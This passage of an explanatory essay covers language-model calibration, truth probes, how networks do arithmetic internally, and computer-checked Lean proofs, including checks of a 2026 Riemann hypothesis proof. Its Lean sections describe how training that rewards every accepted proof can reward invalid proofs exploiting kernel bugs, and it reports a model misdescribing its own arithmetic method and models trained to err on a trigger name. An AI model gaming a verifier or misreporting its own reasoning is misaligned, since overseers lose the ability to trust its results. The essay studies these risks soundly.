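On a later version of Scale Labs' leaderboard, the top model scored 54.8% with a calibration error of 39 points. The next two scored 46.5% and 46.4%, with errors of 20 and 51 points, so higher accuracy does not guarantee better calibration. Longer reasoning may help on this test. Han (2025) reported in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that these two reasoning models had significantly lower calibration errors than their predecessors. Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement between samples instead of stated confidence, so their findings do not contradict Han's.

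The exam exaggerates models' overconfidence because its organisers accepted a question for review only if several leading models of the time failed it (or did no better than chance, if it was multiple-choice). Suppose a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and gets 100 wrong. On an exam of only those 100 questions, it would show 90% confidence and no correct answers. The effect should be weaker for newer models, which the organisers did not use to select the questions. Errors in the answer key also matter, and an outside investigation suggested that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong.

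### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models encourages overconfidence. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better even when p is 1%. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit. Training a model to score well on such tests teaches it to guess rather than abstain.

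"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces some errors to the first phase of training, when a model learns only to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this phase, because no pattern links people to birthdays. Sums do follow a pattern, so this argument does not show that errors in arithmetic are unavoidable.

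Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering and should abstain.

### Testing the remedy

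Wu and colleagues tried early on to train one model to follow different targets, but the model made about as many errors whatever the target was. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason. The training method, GRPO, generates several responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This division usually cancels the effect of the penalty's size.

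For example, suppose six of eight responses are right and two are wrong, and each right answer earns one point. With a 50% target, a wrong answer costs one point, so the average reward is 0.5 and each wrong response is 1.5 points below average. With a 90% target, a wrong answer costs nine points, so the average is −1.5 and each wrong response is 7.5 points below it. The standard deviations are 0.87 and 4.33, and dividing by them gives each wrong response a score of −1.73 in both cases. The training signal is therefore identical, although the instructions set different targets.

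He and colleagues dropped the division. Penalties at high targets could then overwhelm the rest of the training, so they gradually scaled down all the rewards at those targets, which leaves the best decision unchanged. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% across eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

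They also trained a 30-billion-parameter model and measured how far its accuracy fell below the target, averaged over ten targets from 0% to 90%. For RLCR, they discarded answers whose stated confidence was below the target.

| Test | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RLCR | Confidence targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.0 points | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| MATH-500 | 1.4 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
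| AIME 2024 | 22.1 points | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 37.2 points | 36.7 points | 36.8 points |

The GSM8K result shows little, because a model that gets 95% of the questions right meets a 90% target by answering everything. AIME is a much better test, since the model solved only 27% of the problems when it had to answer them all. Confidence targets worked on AIME, though no better than RLCR, and barely helped on SimpleQA. They can therefore teach a model to abstain on some kinds of question while leaving it badly overconfident on others.

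### Probes for truth

A probe might reveal that a model represents an answer as wrong even while stating it. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to train such a probe without labelled answers. They turned each question into a pair of opposite statements, such as "97 is prime" and "97 is not prime". They then trained the probe on the model's activations for both statements, so that its two probabilities would add up to 100% and be far from 50%.

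Truth satisfies those conditions, but so does any other property that exactly one statement in each pair has, such as being the one a particular person would agree with. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method could pick up such features, including irrelevant words they had added to the text. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout satisfies the conditions equally well, so telling which is which requires outside information. Probes trained on labelled answers can make similar mistakes, and *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports one in its title.

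Alex Mallen and colleagues built "quirky" models to check what a probe has found. They trained the models to make systematic errors on addition and other tasks whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on prompts without Bob could often still recover the right answer when the model gave Bob's wrong one. This is encouraging, but the researchers had deliberately trained the models to make these errors, and the models also had to do the task correctly in other contexts. A model that had never learned the right method might have no correct answer to recover.

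Ordinary arithmetic errors can come with a similar internal signal. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could predict the first digit of the correct sum even when the model's output was wrong. The probes probably weren't doing the addition themselves, because they could recover the two numbers almost perfectly in early layers but could predict the sum accurately only in deeper ones. However, *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that a probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it.

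### Whether probes transfer to mathematics

Researchers have no correct answers to open problems, so they would have to train a probe on something else. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on trivia questions to predict, before a model wrote anything, whether it would answer correctly. For models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes also worked on other kinds of factual question and predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did. They did much worse on mathematical reasoning.

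A linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space, so researchers can compare probes by the angle between their directions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that the directions for most pairs of tasks were nearly perpendicular, and that those for mathematics tasks were distinct from the others. Probes may not transfer far even within arithmetic. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), their performance fell quickly on expressions with more than one operation.

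*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) found mathematical errors much harder to predict than harmful responses. In five Qwen and Llama models, tracking activations through the whole chain of reasoning did not improve predictions when a probe trained on GSM8K was used on the harder MATH problems, or when one trained on MATH was used on GSM8K.

A probe that predicts a model's mathematical errors may be detecting only that a question is hard. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested this by comparing probes on the model's own activations with probes that had no access to them. The model's own activations gave no consistent advantage on MATH, and on GSM1K, a set of school problems, the outside probes usually did better. Detecting hard problems is still useful, but it does not show that the model's activations contain private information about whether its answer is right.

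### Measuring how stable a belief is

Two beliefs can have the same probability but differ in how easily other information would undermine them. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) give the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. They use a probe to sort statements into those the model believes, disbelieves or leaves open. They then estimate the probability of each belief given each of the other statements that the model does not disbelieve. A belief's stability is the share of those statements that leave its probability above a threshold.

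Dies and colleagues tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Average stability was typically 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical uses of drugs. When the researchers repeatedly challenged beliefs that had the same probability in conversation, the less stable ones shifted more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

The experiments did not cover mathematics, where the measure would depend on probes that often transfer badly. Like consistency, high stability would not show that a belief is true.

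### One theorem and many samples

Calibration is measured over a collection of answers, so a model can be well calibrated overall and still fail completely on a rare kind of question. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence. It gets 900 of 990 textbook problems right, but all ten questions about unusual theorems wrong. Its calibration is perfect because 90% of its answers are right, but its 90% confidence in the next unusual theorem is unreliable.

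Researchers could measure calibration separately for unusual theorems, but they would need roughly 140 independent examples with known answers to estimate an accuracy of about 90% to within five points. They would also have to decide which theorems count as similar. Philosophers face the same difficulty in choosing the range of cases over which to measure reliability.

A different weakness of agreement among samples is that it can be close to calibrated overall without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model uses a correct method on 900 questions and a faulty one on 100, and that 95% of its samples agree on each question. The most common answer is right 90% of the time, so the calibration error is only five points. But agreement is just as high on the 100 questions the model gets wrong.

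Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten independent trials it answered 2 or 3 every time, although the correct answer is 1. Models process text as tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. Two other companies' models made similar mistakes, so agreement between different models can come from a shared weakness. DeepSeek-R1, which spelled the word out letter by letter, counted correctly. Agreement is therefore better evidence when the answers come from different methods, such as a model's own reasoning and a program that divides 91 by 7.

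## What networks compute inside when they do arithmetic

A model's answers do not show how it computed them. A network that has added correctly in every test may have memorised a table, learned a general procedure, or combined rules of thumb that happen to give the right sums in those tests. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out which by inferring the procedure from the network's weights and activations.

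### A clock with 113 hours

The clearest success concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of inputs. The network trained on 30% of them and eventually got almost all the others right as well. It works roughly as follows:

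1. It turns each number into angles. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. This network relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines the two numbers' sines and cosines, using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. This gives the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. An angle that passes a full turn starts again from zero, so the wrapping needs no extra step.
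3. For every possible answer c, it calculates cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) at each frequency and adds up the results. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer, so the correct answer gets the highest total.

A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 instead of 1, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is almost one full turn. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores about 1.4.

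Finding sines and cosines inside a network does not show that it uses them. Nanda and colleagues tested this by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network's computation and measuring the effect. A lower loss is better:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using one frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
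| Remove the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) from the neurons' activity | 5.27 |

Assigning equal probability to each of the 113 answers would give a loss of ln 113, about 4.7, so the network did worse than chance once the ten directions were removed. Keeping only the five frequencies in the output improved performance, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

Running the network on all 12,769 pairs would be enough to measure its accuracy, but inspecting it revealed progress during training that ordinary test scores didn't show. The network memorised its training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data. For the next 8,000 passes it still did badly on other pairs, but its performance when restricted to the five frequencies had already begun to improve. Test accuracy jumped only later, while training was removing the memorised answers. A tester who looked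 only at the scores during those 8,000 passes would have concluded that the network had only memorised its training pairs.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Similar networks can learn different procedures for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two designs to add modulo 59. A standard transformer learned the procedure above, which they call the clock. Attention controls how much each input contributes in a transformer, and the second design kept it constant whatever the input. A network with constant attention cannot easily multiply sines by cosines, and this one learned a procedure they call the pizza.

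The pizza network also places the numbers round a circle, but takes the midpoint between the two being added. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 5 and the midpoint of 2 and 4 lie on the same line through the centre, and both pairs add up to 6. Each line corresponds to one total, so the network can find the sum from the line the midpoint is on.

The pizza procedure fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock face. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the totals differ. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. A network's score for the correct answer should therefore depend on how far apart the two numbers are if it uses the pizza procedure, but not if it uses the clock procedure.

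Zhong and colleagues checked this by isolating one circle at a time in the second network. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's output scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. The network got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. More circles helped because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The clock network got every sum right with three circles.

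*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both procedures are versions of a more abstract one, in which each circle narrows down the possible answers and the circles together single one out. This may better describe what such networks have in common. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found circular representations and the same trigonometric identities in a very different design, an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures. Predicting errors, however, requires knowing which specific procedure a network uses. Someone who knows that it uses the pizza procedure can concentrate on pairs that are nearly opposite, instead of testing all pairs alike.

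### How language models add

Language models are much larger and learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text. Researchers have so far only partly explained how these models add, and the explanations do not entirely agree.

According to *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result in a certain range or with certain final digits, and raise the scores of answers that fit. For example, one neuron in layer 30 raises the scores of 5, 05 and 005, and the study classes it partly as a detector of results from 4 to 6. No single neuron computes the sum, but enough of them together can produce the right answer.

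*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports a method closer to the clock, in which three language models represent a number as a point on a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring. The position along the spring gives the number's size, and the position around it repeats at regular intervals, as final digits repeat every ten numbers. In one model, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b from the helices for a and b, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. At some layers, a helix with nine parameters fitted the model's activity better than a general statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

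The a + b helix is good evidence that the models represent the answer as a helix. The study also treats it as compelling evidence that they use the clock procedure, but it is weaker evidence for that, because a different procedure could produce the same representation.

In a 2025 study on their Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They broke the network's activity down into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, and mapped how the features affect one another. The model used two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the total, with features for "near 36" and "near 60" leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other found the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths produced 95.

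The estimate can be rough because totals that end in 5 are ten apart. An estimate of 92 is enough to choose 95 over 85, though an estimate of 89 would be closer to 85. If the model combines the two paths by choosing the nearest total with the right last digit, its wrong answers on such sums should often be off by exactly 10, which a tester could check.

The Anthropic researchers also showed that the last-digit feature affects what the model writes. The feature for 6 and 9 was active in many texts that are not obviously about arithmetic, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, and the model correctly predicted 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that represents 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

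In all these accounts, the network represents a number's rough size and some repeating pattern, such as its last digit. The accounts may partly describe the same activity in different terms, since a circle that completes one turn every ten numbers holds the same information as ten separate detectors for the last digit. The real disagreement is over whether the network combines the two numbers with one formula or with many separate rules.

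A model that adds angles uses the same formula for every pair of numbers in its range, so success on some pairs is a reason to expect success on the rest. A model that uses a collection of rules may have too few rules for some pairs. The studies examined different models with different methods, and they do not settle how models add. They also cover only short sums that a model answers at once, so they provide little evidence about sums of 30-digit numbers, where accuracy can fall sharply.

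### When a model describes its own method

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95, the researchers asked how it got that result. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But when they traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same estimate and last-digit table as before.

The researchers attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add through whatever changes to its weights reduced its errors. This process does not require the explanation to match the calculation.

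The explanation is still a correct way to work out 36 + 59, and a reader can use it to check the answer, but it is a poor guide to how the model handles other sums. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so a user who believed the explanation would expect the model to add ten-digit numbers the same way. An estimate and a last digit are not enough for numbers that long, because the estimate would have to be accurate enough to determine all the other digits.

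In this case the model answered in one word and explained its answer afterwards. If a model instead writes out the columns before it answers, the answer can depend on what it has written. But models increasingly manage without written steps. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Any steps such a model does write may reveal less about how it reached an answer, although anyone can still check whether they are valid.

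### From an explanation to a guarantee

Ablation can support an explanation of a network, but it does not prove how accurate the network is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation to construct proofs of accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64<sup>4</sup> (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

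The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the numbers they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. If the input is 62, 62, 62, 63, the 63 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as each 62, which is about 53% of the total. This is one of the harder cases. If the other three numbers are much smaller, the largest gets nearly all the attention.

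Each guarantee combines a program and a theorem. The program calculates a number from a network's weights. The theorem is that, for every network of this design, this number is no greater than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a network therefore gives a proven lower bound on its accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure the length of the proof by the number of operations in the run.

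The simplest program tries every input. The others use more and more of the explanation to avoid doing so:

| What the proof relies on | Approximate number of operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the network's method (brute force) | 2<sup>47</sup>, or 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| How the parts of the network fit together | 2<sup>25</sup>, or 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also that attention rises steadily with size | 2<sup>21</sup>, or 2 million | 70.2% |

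The second proof works because attention produces a weighted average. If neither of two smaller numbers can make the network answer wrongly on its own, a mixture of the two can't either. To certify the input 12, 40, 63, 25, the program only has to check simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers, such as 12, 12, 63, 25 and 40, 40, 63, 25. None of these simpler inputs contains more than three different numbers, so there are far fewer than the 16.8 million possible inputs.

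The third proof saves more work by grouping all the numbers that are far enough below the largest one, such as 12 and 40, and assuming that the network handles each of them as badly as it handles the worst of them. Any input the proof cannot certify counts as an error. The bound of 70.2% therefore reflects the weakness of the proof, since the networks also got almost all the remaining inputs right.

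Brute force gives the best bound, but it soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. Each extra number multiplies the number of cases by 64, so ten numbers give about 10<sup>18</sup> cases. Gross and colleagues chose inputs of four numbers because that was the largest size for which they could still run the brute-force proof for comparison.

### Why unexplained parts weaken the bound

Nanda and colleagues deleted the parts of their network that they had not explained and found that it still worked. But someone trying to prove that a network works has to assume that the unexplained parts take whatever values would harm its performance most.

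Some of this pessimism comes from combining worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one part of a network adds 10 points to the right answer when the last number is odd and nothing when it is even, while another part does the reverse. The right answer always gains 10 points, but a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately can't guarantee any gain. Gross and colleagues used a technique that recovers some of this loss. Without it, the bound fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

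Small errors are a harder problem because they may have no pattern that a proof could use. Suppose the right answer is ahead by 5 points, and 100 unexplained terms each raise or lower its lead by 0.1. If the directions are independent and equally likely, the total effect is typically about 0.1 × √100 = 1 point, and the answer is safe. If all 100 terms lower the lead, it falls by 10 points and the right answer loses. A proof has to allow for this case unless we know enough about how the terms are related to rule it out.

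Gross and colleagues ran into this difficulty with the attention pattern. Its main component, the preference for larger numbers, was about 620 times as large as the next one, so reducing the whole pattern to that component left little error. But the pattern is the product of several matrices. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

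In proofs that used this simplification, the bound tended to be better for networks whose attention was closer to a single component. A proven bound can therefore also serve as a score for an explanation. If two explanations lead to proofs of the same length, the one that leaves out less of what the network does should give the higher bound.

The method also worked on 604 other networks that take different numbers of inputs. These networks are still very small, with one attention layer and none of the blocks of neurons that build the a + b helix in language models. Gross and colleagues suggest that larger networks might need guarantees based on how errors typically combine. Such guarantees would be easier to obtain but would no longer be certain.

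Even the 95.3% bound is a looser estimate of accuracy than a simple random test can give. If a network made one mistake on 1,000 random inputs, we could conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate was below about 0.5%, whereas the proof allows an error rate of up to 4.7%. The proof is better at excluding rare exceptions. A network that behaved like quus, and failed on just one unusual combination of numbers, would probably pass the random test, but that combination could not be among the inputs that the proof certifies.

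### How much of a network people can explain

Researchers disagree about how far such explanations can extend to large models. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is optimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that many researchers misread the main examples when they concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron responses in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, with 2–4% not yet understood, but calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict their activity.

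Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports an objection from Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind. He thinks it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, even if people understand part of it, because the neuron may do something different in combination with another.

Two leading teams have moved away from seeking complete explanations. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how networks work, but over the past year has turned towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a growing need to explain unwanted behaviour in AI models and catch it as it happens. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and others at Google DeepMind had announced a similar shift from ambitious reverse engineering to solving practical problems directly.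 Neither team was trying to certify arithmetic, but incomplete explanations are a particular obstacle to proofs like those of Gross and colleagues, which have to allow for the worst case in every unexplained part.

Even in the network with 113 numbers, 79 of the 512 neurons did not fit the single-frequency description well. That gap is harmless because anyone can run all 12,769 sums through the network, but there are far too many sums of two 30-digit numbers to run them all. A few unexplained neurons in a language model could cause an error only for some rare combination of digits, and an accurate description of all the other neurons would not rule that out.

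A partial explanation of how a network works is often more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. Suppose researchers looked inside a network that classifies numbers as prime or composite and found checks for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5, but no others. They could not be sure they had found every check, since one for 7 might be somewhere they had not looked. But they would know to try 91, which is 7 × 13, and the network's answer would show whether the gap was real.

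## Proofs checked by computer

If a network writes out a proof and a separate program checks each step, nobody has to find every gap inside the network. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2015, is a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Mathematicians have since built Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems written in Lean.

Mathematicians turned to such programs partly because human referees could not fully verify some proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that twelve referees reviewed the proof for four years and then said they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales wanted more certainty, so he started a project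 in 2003 to have a computer check the proof, and finished it in 2014.

### Statement, proof object and kernel

This is a complete Lean proof that 48 + 76 = 124:

```
theorem bill : 48 + 76 = 124 := by
  rfl
```

The first line names the theorem "bill" and states it. The second line gives the proof, `rfl` (short for reflexivity), which makes Lean calculate both sides and confirm that they are the same. If someone changes 124 to 125, Lean reports an error.

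Lean's elaborator, a large program, translates these lines into a proof object, which spells out the argument in a very small formal language. The kernel, a much smaller program, then checks the proof object. The elaborator may have bugs, and the person or AI system that wrote the lines may have been confused, but the kernel should still reject a faulty proof object.

In Lean's logic, every object has a type. The type of 48 is "natural number", and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose Mathlib has a function that turns a proof that a number is divisible by 4 into a proof that it is even. Given a proof that 124 is divisible by 4, it returns a proof that 124 is even. If someone gives it a proof that 126 is divisible by 6, the types do not match, and the kernel rejects the step. To check a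 long proof, the kernel makes a huge number of these comparisons, none of which requires judging whether an idea is plausible.

### What a user still has to trust

The kernel's verdict is only as good as several other things:

- The formal statement has to say what its readers think it says. Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement.
- The axioms have to be acceptable. Lean has three standard ones. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, one lets mathematicians merge objects they regard as the same (such as 1/2 and 2/4), and one is a form of the axiom of choice.
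- The kernel has to apply the rules correctly.
- The compiler that turned the kernel's source code into machine code has to work, and so does the computer that runs it. To save time, the kernel adds whole numbers with fast machine arithmetic instead of working through the definition of addition one step at a time, so that code has to be right too.

The axioms are the easiest to check. Anyone can declare a new axiom in Lean, so if someone declared the Riemann hypothesis as one, the kernel would accept a one-line "proof" of it. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof. The command `#print axioms` reveals both by listing everything a theorem ultimately assumes. For "bill" it lists nothing. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the list also shows whether a proof relied on the result of running compiled code, in which case the user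 must also trust Lean's compiler.

The same manual separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. This is sensible even if an AI system has no wish to deceive anyone, because training that rewards every proof the checker accepts also rewards invalid proofs that it accepts because of a bug.

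For such cases the manual recommends a tool called comparator. The user first writes a challenge file containing the statement without a proof. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, closed off from the rest of the computer, and exports the proof object as plain data. One or more kernels then check the data outside the sandbox. Comparator also confirms that the submission proves exactly the statement in the challenge file, including every definition the statement depends on, and that it uses only permitted axioms. At first, comparator ran only Lean's official kernel. Lean now comes with five kernels, and the manual advises running several of them on any proof that might be malicious.

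### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

On November 12, 2026, eight days before Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof that Lean has supposedly verified. They ask whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. Menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities covered the same four points in their joint statement of November 21. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a log of further checks.

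The Riemann hypothesis states that every complex number at which the zeta function equals 0 has a real part of 1/2, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on. The formal version, which Alpöge did not write, was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it the year before the proof existed, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof.

The Lean code consists of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Sutherland compiled all of them without an error. Dozens of other people also built the library and got the same proof file, and the rebuild at MIT matched it byte for byte. A fault in one person's computer therefore can't explain the result.

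unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the checkers used two independent comparison tools to confirm that the code proves the intended statements and not easier claims under the same names. There are five of these statements, the Riemann hypothesis and versions of it for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. All five proofs rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, so none assumes the hypothesis or leaves a gap marked `sorry`. Sutherland also tested whether the result could be used to prove other claims known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, a test that would probably have failed if the formal definition had been wrong.

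That leaves the possibility of a flaw in Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the joint statement at length. The communities ran the checkers on an inert export of the proof, so any malicious code in the source files could not interfere. Five kernels examined the proof:

| Kernel | How it differs | Outcome | What it helps to exclude |
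|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | The one Lean users rely on every day | Accepted | An invalid step in the proof |
| lean4lean | A rewrite of the official kernel in Lean | Accepted all 175,187 modules | Some slips in the official kernel's C++ code |
| nanoda | An independent kernel in Rust | Accepted in 27 min 42 s | A bug that only the official kernel has |
| con-leche | A kernel in Lean with a formal proof of correctness | Accepted in 3 min 15 s | A mistake in applying Lean's rules |
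| con-ron | A kernel in Rust with a formal proof of correctness | Accepted | The same, in a different programming language |

Some of these five verdicts are less independent than others. Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean* warns that lean4lean derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. At first, lean4lean also stopped on five modules that exceeded a limit on computation, but it accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The two verified kernels add the most evidence, because someone has proved that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. That guarantee covers their source code but not the compiler or the chip. Using two programming languages helps, because a compiler error would have to affect both in the same way.

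Not every check had finished when the communities certified the proof. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that on November 22, Sutherland's log still listed a second run of the official kernel, this time on the complete export, as under way. That run was mainly a precaution, since nanoda and con-leche had already accepted the same export. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the probability of something being wrong was about zero. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

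### Kernel bugs in 2026

Kernels have had serious bugs, several of them in the preceding months, and estimates like Sutherland's have to account for this. The worst kind is a soundness bug, which lets a kernel accept a proof of something false.

On July 22 Lean's developers fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The bug did not affect Comparator, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that an attacker could use it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks already worked.

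They fixed a worse bug six days later. When the kernel processed a certain kind of definition, it failed to check one of the parts. Ramana Kumar had used this bug to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if one starts with any positive whole number and keeps halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, one always reaches 1. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug could make even comparator accept a false proof. skybrian quotes a postmortem in which de Moura reports that the developers had a fix ready an hour after they heard of the problem. De Moura also stresses that the mistake was in the program and not in Lean's logic.

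Kumar's false proof also got past nanoda, which did not have that bug but had a different one that the proof also exploited. Developers had only just fixed nanoda's bug, so a week-old version still accepted the proof.

This weakens a common argument for using several kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of two kernels has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly accepting a faulty proof. Both will then accept an accidental error only once in a million cases. But this calculation does not apply to a proof built to fool both kernels, because their failures are then not independent. An AI system that makes millions of attempts and learns from the accepted ones may behave more like Kumar than like someone who makes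 accidental errors.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists fixes for several soundness bugs. Two of them, including the bug behind the Collatz "disproof", could affect people who used comparator without an external kernel such as nanoda. The next version, in September, fixed three more soundness bugs that developers had found by having AI attack the kernel, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).

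Faults outside the kernel can also make a bad proof look verified. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows a nonsensical proof next to the blue ticks that normally mean Lean has accepted a theorem. Trail of Bits, a security company, found the fault in a basic function for handling text while using GPT-5.6 to review Lean's code.

Lean is not unusual in having soundness bugs. The Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found them in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. A run of discoveries can mean that the software is bad or that people have started to search it properly, and the discoveries in the months before November 2026 suggest mostly the second. Alpöge's proof benefited from the repairs and from two verified kernels. For a bug to explain the result, all five checkers would have to wrongly accept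 the same proof.

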